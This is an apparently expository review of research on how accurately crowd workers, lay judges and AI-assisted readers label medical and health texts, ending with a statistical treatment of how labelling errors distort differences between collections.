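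Crowd workers missed many of the words that medical students marked in *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (Nye, Yang and colleagues, 2018). The team asked 579 Mechanical Turk workers to highlight the words describing the patients, treatments and outcomes in 5,000 abstracts of clinical trials. At least three workers read each abstract, and two medical students marked 200 abstracts for comparison. When the team kept only the words that a majority of workers had highlighted, 90% of the words kept for patients were right, but they covered only 51% of those the students had marked. For treatments the figures were 84% and 43%, and for outcomes 71% and 58%.

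The comparison puts the crowd at a slight disadvantage, because a word counted as correct if either student had marked it, and the students' kappa was only 0.62 to 0.71. Majority voting also increases misses, since it drops any phrase that only one worker in three notices. Nye and colleagues tried a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers and takes neighbouring words into account. It found 76% of the students' words for patients and 80% for treatments, but the share of the words it marked that were correct fell to 72% and 64%.

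Crowd workers erred in the other direction when Shing, Nair and colleagues asked them to rate suicide risk for *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018). Rating risk requires readers to go beyond what a text says and infer the writer's state of mind. Four specialists and a group of CrowdFlower workers rated 245 people who had posted in SuicideWatch, a support forum on Reddit. The specialists saw only the posts, so the reference label is their consensus, not what later happened to the writers.

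| Specialists' consensus | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (36 people) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate (115) | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The crowd chose the same category as the specialists for 123 people, or 50%. In 84 of its 122 errors, the crowd rated the risk too high. It rated 96 people at severe risk, and the specialists agreed on 34 of them.

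Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Shing and colleagues point out that false alarms are probably the better kind of error if the aim is to flag people for a closer look. For judging whether someone's risk is at least moderate, the crowd's sensitivity is 88% and its specificity 63%, which might be good enough for a first screening. But the crowd's labels would be a poor way to count people at severe risk, since they more than double the number.

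The task was also hard for specialists. Two specialists worked from the same detailed instructions as the crowd, and two others from a short list of the categories. The two pairs' ratings agreed on 169 of the 245 people (69%), so the crowd's 50% partly reflects the difficulty of the task.

Lay readers can also underrate risk. Shing and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two novices tended to see no distress in tweets that an expert had labelled as mildly distressed.

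Some published figures don't show the direction of errors. *Crowdsourcing Twitter annotations to identify first-hand experiences of prescription drug use* (2015) covers 1,548 tweets containing keywords for common antidepressants, such as paroxetine, or cognitive enhancers, such as Ritalin. Lay workers judged whether the writer was describing first-hand experience. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.471 between the crowd and a pair of experienced annotators, which it describes as moderate agreement.

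A rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put items in a similar order. A crowd whose scores were consistently too high could still reach a perfect 1, so 0.471 cannot be converted into a sensitivity or used to correct a count. The researchers also trained classifiers on the crowd's labels. The best classifier's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.43, compared with zero for guessing. This measures how well the classifier reproduced the crowd's answers, including any mistakes in them.

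### When the experts may be wrong

All of these comparisons treat the trained readers as correct. Li, Good and Su (2015), in *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, looked at disagreement between such readers. They took 60 sentences from a published collection of medical abstracts in which three experts had marked how a drug and a disease were related. Ten crowd workers read each sentence, with the drug and the disease highlighted, and said whether it described them as definitely associated, speculatively associated or not associated, or made no claim. The crowd's answer matched the published label for 43 sentences, or 72%.

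The crowd matched the experts on all 20 sentences where the three experts had agreed unanimously, but on only 23 of the 40 (58%) where just two had agreed. The workers also agreed with each other less on the sentences that had divided the experts, averaging 50% agreement compared with 92% on the unanimous ones. With only 20 sentences, the crowd's perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%.

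The crowd may have been right in some of its disagreements with the published labels. For example, one sentence reports a suggestion that exposure to benzodiazepines in the womb contributes to malformations such as orofacial clefts. The published label is no relation, but the crowd chose a speculative relation, which Li and colleagues consider more correct.

Another sentence links heart and clotting problems to drugs that inhibit cyclooxygenase, an enzyme. The collection had wrongly marked "cyclooxygenase" itself as the drug. The crowd judged that the two highlighted terms were associated, but the experts' published label was that they were not. The experts' answer is defensible here because the enzyme is not the drug, a difference the workers may not have known.

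Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, go further and reject the assumption that each question has one right answer. They argue that disagreement can come from an ambiguous text or an unclear category as well as from careless work, and that a majority vote throws this information away. Their method, CrowdTruth, keeps it as a score. In their medical test, 15 workers read each sentence, with two medical terms highlighted, and ticked every relation that it expressed from a list that included "treats", "causes" and "none". The score for a relation is

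number of ticks for that relation / √(sum of the squared numbers of ticks for every option)

If 8 workers tick "associated with" and 7 tick "treats", the score for "treats" is 7 / √(64 + 49), or 0.66. A majority vote would accept only "associated with", since fewer than half of the workers chose "treats", but CrowdTruth accepts both at the researchers' cutoff of 0.6. CrowdTruth also removes the answers of workers who constantly disagree with the others.

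The team tested the method on 975 sentences for the relations "causes" and "treats", and measured quality by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. CrowdTruth scored 0.908, a medical expert 0.895 and a majority vote 0.847. The gap between CrowdTruth and the expert could easily be due to chance.

Several details favour the crowd in this comparison:

- The experts were medical students, and only one of them read each sentence.
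- If the crowd and the student agreed, the team accepted their answer as correct, even though both could have been wrong.
- If they disagreed, one of the paper's authors decided who was right.
- The team chose the cutoff of 0.6 because it gave the best F1 on the same sentences.

When the team scored the crowd against the students' labels alone, CrowdTruth did about as well as a majority vote. Together, 15 workers seem to have read these sentences about as well as one medical student, and they cost two-thirds as much.

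Both studies suggest that when a check has no reference labels, a split vote is a reason to show the text to an expert. Workers can split because the text is ambiguous, but also because some of them don't know the terms it uses. For example, they might disagree on whether "Two bars and I slept through the alarm" mentions a benzodiazepine because only some of them know the slang, though the text is clear enough to anyone who does.

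A unanimous vote can be wrong for the same reason, if none of the workers knows the term. Neither study tested this, because both highlighted the medical terms in advance. The workers had to understand how the sentence connected two terms, which depends mostly on ordinary English. These favourable results don't show that crowds can recognise a drug name in running text, which is a different skill.

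### What improved the answers

**Entry quizzes.** Only 32 of the 168 workers who took Li and colleagues' ten-question quiz reached the 70% pass mark, so the results come from a small part of the crowd. The team kept testing those 32 as they worked and would discard all the answers of anyone who fell below the mark. An even smaller share of workers passed Yang and colleagues' test on opioid posts. Both quizzes used questions from the task itself, so they tested more than attention, unlike D5's entry test.

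Neither team ran the task without a quiz, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The results do show that most workers in an unscreened crowd would have been people who fail the quiz. Quizzes also put workers off. Shing and colleagues required workers to read long instructions and then match seven clear examples, and had ratings for only 934 of 1,097 people when participation tailed off. They suspect that, with few paid items left, new workers no longer thought the preparation worthwhile.

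In Gartland and colleagues' study, higher pay got the work done faster but did not make it more accurate. The first phase's 1,500 post reviews took about 441 hours, while workers paid at a higher rate finished 5,000 posts in 33 hours. Accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 92.9% across the first phase's three batches, although most answers were an easy "no", which left this measure little room to improve. The team accepted any complete set of answers that took more than ten seconds, which is less than half a second per question, so pay did not depend on careful reading.

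Gartland and colleagues also conclude that three votes were not significantly better than one. Their figures, 92.8% and 91.8%, are weak evidence either way because they come from different posts, with different pay and partly different wording. In Dumitrache and colleagues' medical test, by contrast, a single worker picked at random scored an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for a majority vote. Single workers ticked far too many relations, and only 22% of their ticks were right.

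Extra votes therefore seem to help most when workers choose from a long list and make different mistakes, and they can't help when every worker makes the same mistake. In Dumitrache and colleagues' data, quality rose with more workers and then levelled off, so a pilot can show how many workers are worth paying for.

After the first phase, Gartland and colleagues rewrote the two questions with the lowest scores. They specified in the question about adverse events that a drug's lack of effect counts as one, and the match rose from 82.5% to 83.5%. They defined each of the seven types of poster in the question about who was posting, and the match fell from 72.5% to 69.6%.

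The first change may have helped by more than one percentage point, because the team also went from three votes to one at the same time. The match on two other hard questions, about the drug's formulation and what it was for, fell by about four points each. It isn't clear that the second change helped, since the match there fell almost as much as on those two questions.

Shing and colleagues' detailed instructions seem to have helped the specialists. The two who used them agreed with each other more closely than the two who used the short version (0.84 against 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa). With only two people in each group, the difference could also come from the individuals. Crowd workers given the same detailed instructions reached only 0.55.

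To judge whether a text "describes stopping the drug because of a side effect", a worker has to find that the writer stopped taking the drug, that there was a side effect, and that the side effect was the reason for stopping. In *On the impact of predicate complexity in crowdsourced classification tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) tested whether it helps to ask about the parts of such a compound question separately. They used five sets of long texts, including research abstracts, product reviews and Wikipedia discussions. Workers answered either one compound question, both parts in a single task, or only one part, in which case the team combined different workers' answers afterwards.

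Each figure below is the F1 score of a majority vote on whether a text met both conditions. About 40% of the texts in each sample met both.

| Texts | One compound question | Both parts in one task | Parts in separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts on exercise games in virtual reality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Abstracts on inequality among older adults | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
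| Wikipedia comments | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Checks of other workers' answers | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Asking both parts in one task improved results in three of the five sets and made them slightly worse in the other two. It also helped in versions of the two sets of abstracts where only about 20% of the texts qualified, raising F1 from 0.57 to 0.70 and from 0.48 to 0.61. Ramírez and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing between the versions. The two-part task also took longer, with the typical time per text rising from 23–34 seconds to 37–54 seconds, and at least half of the workers who looked at it left during training.

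Splitting a technical predicate also leaves less for experts to judge, although this experiment did not test that advantage. A lay worker can judge whether the writer stopped taking the drug, so an expert needs to judge only whether the symptom described is a side effect.

In *One size fits all*, a recent project on patients' social media posts, two data scientists did the labelling. They used guidelines written with drug-development professionals and could consult pharmaceutical experts. The paper argues that this support made annotators with a medical background unnecessary. Such support is plausible for two people who stay with a project, but it would be hard to offer to hundreds of anonymous workers.

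### Answers written by language models

These results can guide a new check only if today's crowd workers still do the reading themselves. Recent estimates of how many use a language model differ widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025, logging typing, copying and pasting. They found signs that a language model had helped to write at least one free-text answer for fewer than 10% of 50 participants on Prolific and more than 80% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers a model had written, or distinguish a polished answer from one written entirely by a model.

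Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread, though it doesn't measure the share of answers affected. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 said they had seen answers written by language models. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to report such answers, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them.

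Fully automated participants seem to be much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected them in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. Most of those detected behaved more like scripted bots than like language models. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, writes in an open letter that the company's research team did the study, so Prolific has an interest in the result. The study's low figures are compatible with Xu and Malkin's high one, because a person who copies an answer from a chatbot is not an automated participant.

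The high rates on Mechanical Turk matter because D5, Gartland and colleagues, and Nye and colleagues all recruited there. Researchers have since been moving to platforms with better quality controls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, so a 2018 result from Mechanical Turk is a poor guide to what the same task would produce there now.

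Nearly all of this evidence concerns surveys and written answers, and none of it gives a rate of chatbot use for yes/no labels. Workers who only click "yes" or "no" save no typing by using a chatbot, but an unfamiliar drug name is a good reason to consult one. Such use would also be harder to detect, because a click leaves no writing style to examine.

Help from a chatbot might make crowd workers' labels more accurate, since the chatbot may correctly identify a term like 4-AcO-DMT. But the person running the check would then be paying for an LLM judge without knowing which model it was or what prompt it was given. If a similar model had produced the finding, both could make the same mistake, and the check would no longer be independent.

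Precautions against workers using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked participants on Prolific not to use AI, they found no signs of it among 50 people. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, and the quality of the data fell. Ordinary attention checks are little use, because language models pass them easily. A pilot with experts' reference labels still measures how accurate the answers are, whether workers or chatbots produced them. But accuracy that depends on a chatbot may change if workers switch models between the pilot and the real check.

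## How non-experts do when asked whether a medical claim is true

Suppose a system reports that posts in one forum "make a false claim about COVID-19" more often than posts in another. One post says that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. A crowd worker can see what the post claims, but the post doesn't show whether the claim is true. The worker has to remember the answer, look it up or judge by how the claim sounds.

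Reading a medical claim carefully does little to help non-experts judge whether it is true, because most of them never learned the answer. Judging a claim by how it sounds can mislead even people whose general view is right. For example, someone who firmly believes that masks work may reject a true statement that one kind works poorly. A search can find the answer, but it can also lead back to the source of a false claim. The reference label is also less certain, since fact-checkers and clinicians often disagree about such claims.

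### Sixty statements about the pandemic

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes an experiment that began in May 2020 with 60 statements about COVID-19, all made between February and early April 2020. The statements came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, with ten from each of its six rating levels: "pants on fire", "false", "mostly false", "half true", "mostly true" and "true".

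Ten Mechanical Turk workers rated each statement on PolitiFact's scale. They used a search engine that hid PolitiFact's pages, and had to support each rating with a link to their evidence and at least 15 words of justification.

The crowd's average ratings broadly followed PolitiFact's, except that workers rated "pants on fire" and "false" statements about the same. The averages reliably separated levels three or more steps apart, such as "false" and "mostly true", but not neighbouring levels. When Soprano merged PolitiFact's six levels into two or three groups, the averages clearly separated the groups.

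Individual workers did much worse. They chose the same level as PolitiFact 13% to 21% of the time, depending on their political views, while choosing at random among the six levels would match it 17% of the time. Their average error was about 1.4 levels, compared with 1.5 for answering "mostly false" every time. One worker's rating therefore provides very little information, and ratings become useful only when several workers' ratings are combined and their errors partly cancel out.

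The mean of the workers' ratings matched PolitiFact best, followed by the median and then the majority vote. If four workers choose "true", three choose "false" and three choose "mostly false", the majority vote is "true", even though six of the ten doubt the statement. With the levels numbered from 0 to 5, the mean is 2.9, or about "half true".

Even the pooled result may overstate how well the crowd can judge claims. The search engine hid PolitiFact but not other fact-checking sites, and about 12% of the links that workers gave as evidence led to Snopes and 7% to FactCheck.org. Some workers had therefore found a published verdict instead of working one out. They couldn't do this for a claim that a machine has just generated, because nobody will have published a verdict on it yet.

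Soprano's team repeated the task with new workers in June, July and August. Workers' agreement with PolitiFact fell, although more was known about the virus by then. The average time per statement dropped from 222 seconds in May to 140 in August. The team also read workers' answers on 24 of the most misjudged statements. In May, 27 of 186 answers had an irrelevant link and a justification that explained nothing, compared with 166 of 220 in August.

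People who returned for the August round spent 213 seconds per statement, and returning workers' errors did not rise over the months. Soprano therefore attributes the decline to the quality of the new workers, not the age of the statements. Returning workers may have improved with practice, or conscientious people may have been more likely to come back. Either way, a crowd's accuracy in one month is weak evidence of its accuracy three months later, even on the same platform with the same statements.

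The 24 misjudged statements show several ways in which lay judges go wrong:

- **Plausibility.** For 13 statements, workers went by how believable the claim sounded. In most of these cases they had found a page with the correct verdict and overrode it with their own opinion. Some doubted a true statement that nobody had suggested cancelling Mardi Gras.
- **Caution.** Five statements made alarming claims on which there was little reliable evidence, such as how long the virus survives. Most workers found articles rating them false but chose a middle level, and some argued that it was safer to assume the worst.
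- **Specialised content.** Four statements were hard for anyone to judge, for instance because they turned on medical terms or legal knowledge.
- **The wrong question.** Workers rated four "pants on fire" statements as true, probably because the person named really had said them. Some even wrote in their justification that the statement was false.

The last mistake is the reverse of doubting a tweet when asked only what it says. Clearer instructions might prevent it. They would help less with workers who judged by plausibility, because those workers already had the right answer in front of them.

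### Why one crowd matched fact-checkers and another did not

Research on news articles has produced mixed results. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected for possible fact-checking, some of them about health. They recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate articles on seven scales related to accuracy after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in detail.

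The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. The average rating of eight lay people, balanced by political party and told who had published the article, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 lay people, the correlation was 0.66. The researchers conclude that a small crowd can approximate professional judgement.

This comparison slightly favours the crowd. The 0.66 measures agreement with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one fact-checker's ratings. The 0.62 measures agreement between individual fact-checkers. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agree with each other, their ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three. The crowd did well for people who had read two sentences, but probably not as well as another professional would have.

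In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found that crowds did worse than a single fact-checker. They collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 popular articles, all within 72 hours of publication. In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, they report that a crowd's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Limiting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised its agreement with fact-checkers to 64%.

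Godel and colleagues' task was probably harder. They used only articles from publishers known for false stories, while Facebook's selection included mainstream publishers. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so the truth about them was better established. Godel's respondents also saw the full article, which can make a misleading story more persuasive. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

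Pooling explains part of the gap. Allen and colleagues averaged detailed ratings and mainly measured whether true articles scored higher than the rest. Given one true article and one that was false, misleading or undecided, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. A general tendency to believe too much doesn't affect this measure. If every worker rated every article one point too high, the order of the articles would stay the same, but a rule that accepts anything above the middle of the scale would let through too many false ones.

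Lay judges do seem to rate claims as truer than they are. Allen and colleagues' best cutoff for calling an article true was slightly above the middle of the scale, and in the first three rounds of the COVID-19 experiment workers overrated the truth of statements more often than they underrated it. Setting a suitable cutoff requires some articles with known answers. When Godel and colleagues trained machine-learning models to combine the crowd's answers, the best model reached 68%, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the same articles.

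The crowd was also less reliable when fact-checkers disagreed, which is when a check most needs help. In Allen and colleagues' data, classification was about 83% accurate when all three fact-checkers agreed and 74% when they didn't. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reviews community fact-checking schemes and concludes that they cannot replace professional fact-checkers.

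News articles offer clues that a medical statement may lack, such as a sensational headline or a familiar publisher. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, screened to remove stylistic giveaways. Before receiving any help, lay judges correctly identified claims as true or false about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

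### What searching the web does

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which American adults rated recent news articles. Searching online made participants believe both true and false articles more. The researchers took the most common verdict of professional fact-checkers as correct.

| Experiment | Who was compared | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
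|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People asked to search, against others | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 | As in 2, with articles three to six months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 only | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5 | People required to search, against others | +10.7 | +15 |

In the COVID-19 experiment in June 2020, 386 people rated a false article. Searching made them about 20% more likely to call the article true. In the second experiment, after searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article accepted it, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one rejected it.

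Experiments 2 to 4 did not include people who rated an article twice without searching, so some of the change may come from rating the article a second time. Experiments 1 and 5 avoid this problem by comparing separate groups. In both, searching raised belief in true articles a little more than in false ones. That would be a small gain in knowledge, but most of the effect was a general increase in belief.

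The fifth experiment also recorded what Google returned. Among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, searching increased belief in false articles. Among those who saw only highly reliable sites, belief was about the same as among people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, since people who get poor results may differ in other ways.

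Search terms made a large difference to what people found. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a false article that predicted an "engineered famine", searches with that phrase returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" returned none. People checking a medical claim could sensibly be told to search for the drug and the symptom in neutral words instead of pasting in the claim, though these experiments did not test that instruction.

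Searching worked better in another study. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misinforming videos before and after searching the internet, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants were already sceptical, which may have led them to look for corrections. Because the result covers only misinforming videos, the lower ratings could also mean that searching made people more suspicious of everything.

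Skill at searching may not be enough when a question is technical. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this with *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in another field spent more than half an hour per question on average. They could use the web but not AI assistants, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 65% for specialists in the question's field.

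GPQA is an extreme case because its questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching, and many medical claims are far easier to look up. Still, it shows that intelligent people with time and web access cannot always make up for not knowing the subject. They need to know which search terms to use and which of two conflicting pages to believe.

GPQA has since lost most of its value for comparing the best language models. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, and by late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on the benchmark's most carefully checked subset. The 34% figure is still a useful measure of how well non-experts could do with only a search engine. A non-expert could now probably get most of the answers by pasting the questions into a current model, but still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

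### What an AI adviser does

Lay people judge medical advice partly by how it reads. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or a language model had written them. They rated the model's answers as at least as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'. Even the model's low-accuracy answers had slightly higher average ratings than the doctors' answers, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants were about as willing to act on these low-accuracy answers as on a doctor's advice.

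That experiment measured trust, while *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's help led people to better answers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers.

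Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action, and only about 43% of all answers to that question were right.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, people often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, users struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions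 users finally listed, 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

Someone checking a ready-made claim would avoid much of the first problem by giving the model the whole claim. The second problem would remain, because the judge must still decide whether to believe the reply. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident. All three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and make fewer errors, but greater accuracy doesn't make the remaining errors easier for a lay person to spot.

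People with some training may get more from the same kind of help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

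The students may have described the cases more fully or been better at recognising good suggestions. But the trial used different cases from Bean and colleagues' study and required a different kind of answer, so the contrast can't show that training made the difference. A fairer test would give lay people and students the same cases and the same model.

### One adviser or two

If a judge cannot tell whether an adviser is right, a second adviser who argues the opposite might expose the first one's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, discussed it with GPT-4o over three rounds and then rated it again. In the debate version, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In the other version, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was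 right about half the time. The models could cite relevant scientific sources in both versions.

In 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage at 10 percentage points, the gap between the final figures. The debate sessions started slightly ahead, so comparing the changes gives about 8 points. Nearly all the advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Sceptical judges improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with a single adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

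The single adviser's average hides two opposite effects. The table combines the researchers' results according to which answer the adviser defended.

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers, arguing for opposite answers | 448 | 63% | 70% |

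A single adviser moved judges about as far in the wrong direction as in the right one. Debate produced a smaller gain but did less harm. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

The table also implies that a single adviser would leave judges more accurate than debate did if it were right more than about 70% of the time, assuming the two effects stayed the same size. A good current model may well exceed 70% on ordinary medical claims, but its accuracy on obscure ones is harder to predict, and measuring it would require a pilot with expert answers. Rahman and colleagues' adviser had to defend whichever side it drew, whereas a chatbot normally tries to give the right answer.

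Debate also left judges with a better sense of how much they knew. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate but 0.335 after hearing one adviser, worse than if they had always claimed to be 50% sure. When judges with mainstream views stuck to a wrong answer, their confidence rose about twice as much after hearing one adviser as after a debate.

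The experiment did not include people who read the scientific sources or thought again for the same eleven minutes. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from the evidence quoted rather than from the advisers arguing with each other. A debate also needs evidence to quote, and there may be none for a newly generated claim.

Of the aids in these experiments, debate has the best evidence of adding to lay judges' knowledge, because it improved their accuracy without relying on a trustworthy adviser. A single AI adviser can add more if it is usually right, but it makes lay judges more confident whether or not it is, and they are poor at telling the difference. Searching the web mostly made people more willing to believe what they had read. Even after a debate, three judgements in ten were wrong, which is too many for most medical checks. It is safer for lay judges to record which claim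 each post makes and for an expert to decide once whether each distinct claim is true.

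## What labelling errors do to a reported finding

Lay judges make mistakes even when they only record what each post claims. Gartland and colleagues' crowd, for example, seems to have missed nearly four in ten true cases. A finding like D5's compares two collections, and such mistakes can distort the difference between them. If judges err equally often in both collections, a real difference looks smaller than it is, but if they err more often in one, they can create a difference that does not exist.

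### When judges err equally in both collections

Let p be the true share of texts in a collection that satisfy a predicate. Judges with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp correctly mark Se × p of the texts as true, and wrongly mark another (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) as true. The share they report is therefore

observed share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

The final term, 1 − Sp, does not depend on p. If Se and Sp are the same in both collections, that term cancels when we subtract one share from the other:

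observed V = (Se + Sp − 1) × true V

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for imperfect diagnostic tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method from 1978 and derives the equation for the observed share.

Suppose 30% of the texts in collection A and 10% of those in B satisfy the predicate, and judges have a sensitivity (Se) of 0.6 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.95. They will report 21.5% for A and 10.5% for B. The observed V is 0.11 instead of 0.20, because the errors multiply the true difference by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.55 here. Error rates that are the same in both collections can't create a difference where none exists. They reverse a real one only if Se + Sp is below 1, which means that judges are less likely to mark a text as satisfying the predicate when it does than when it doesn't.

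A smaller difference takes more texts to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of texts needed from each collection is roughly

n = 6.18 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the shares that the judges report. Perfect judges would need 47 texts per collection in this example, and these judges need 135. If a team planned for perfect judges and collected only 47, its chance of detecting the difference would fall to about 43%.

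Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, calculated how labelling errors would affect a trial with 2,512 hospital patients. The trial tested whether prompting clinicians led them to discuss the goals of care with more patients, and a language model searched the medical records for such discussions. With perfect labels, the trial would have had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The model's sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity 89.2%, which raised the smallest detectable difference to 7.6 points. The team decided to have people check every passage the model flagged, to remove the false alarms.

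False alarms are especially damaging when a report gives a ratio, such as "three times as often", instead of a difference. In the example, the true ratio is 3 and the judges' ratio is about 2. If the judges raised no false alarms, they would report 18% and 6%, and the ratio would still be 3.

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives an example from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). A questionnaire with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88 classed 48% of men on the drug and 14% of those on placebo as having normal erectile function. After correction for the questionnaire's errors, the shares were 43% and 2%. The difference between them rose only from 34 to 41 percentage points, but the ratio rose from 3.5 to almost 19. A ratio is therefore unreliable when the predicate is rare in one collection, unless judges raise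 almost no false alarms.

### When one collection is harder to judge

Suppose people in forum A call drugs by familiar names, while people in forum B use newer slang. Judges catch 90% of the true cases in A but only 40% in B, and their specificity is 95% in both. If 20% of the texts in each forum satisfy the predicate, the judges will report 22% for A and 12% for B, a 10-point difference due entirely to their errors.

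The table compares this case with three others. Specificity is 0.95 throughout.

| Case | True shares, A and B | Sensitivity, A and B | Observed shares, A and B | True V | Observed V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference shrinks | 30%, 10% | 0.6, 0.6 | 21.5%, 10.5% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| False difference appears | 20%, 20% | 0.9, 0.4 | 22%, 12% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Difference reverses | 20%, 30% | 0.9, 0.4 | 22%, 15.5% | −0.10 | 0.065 |
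| Real difference disappears | 30%, 12% | 0.4, 0.9 | 15.5%, 15.2% | 0.18 | 0.003 |

If the judges' sensitivity is 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B, and the true share in A is 20%, the true share in B would have to exceed about 49% before the judges reported a higher share in B than in A.

A pilot that reports one accuracy figure for both collections together could miss labelling errors large enough to create a false finding. With equal numbers of texts from each collection, judges label about 88% of the texts correctly when the real difference shrinks and 89% when the false difference appears.

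If the true share p is the same in both collections, the false difference is

(Se in A − Se in B) × p + (Sp in B − Sp in A) × (1 − p)

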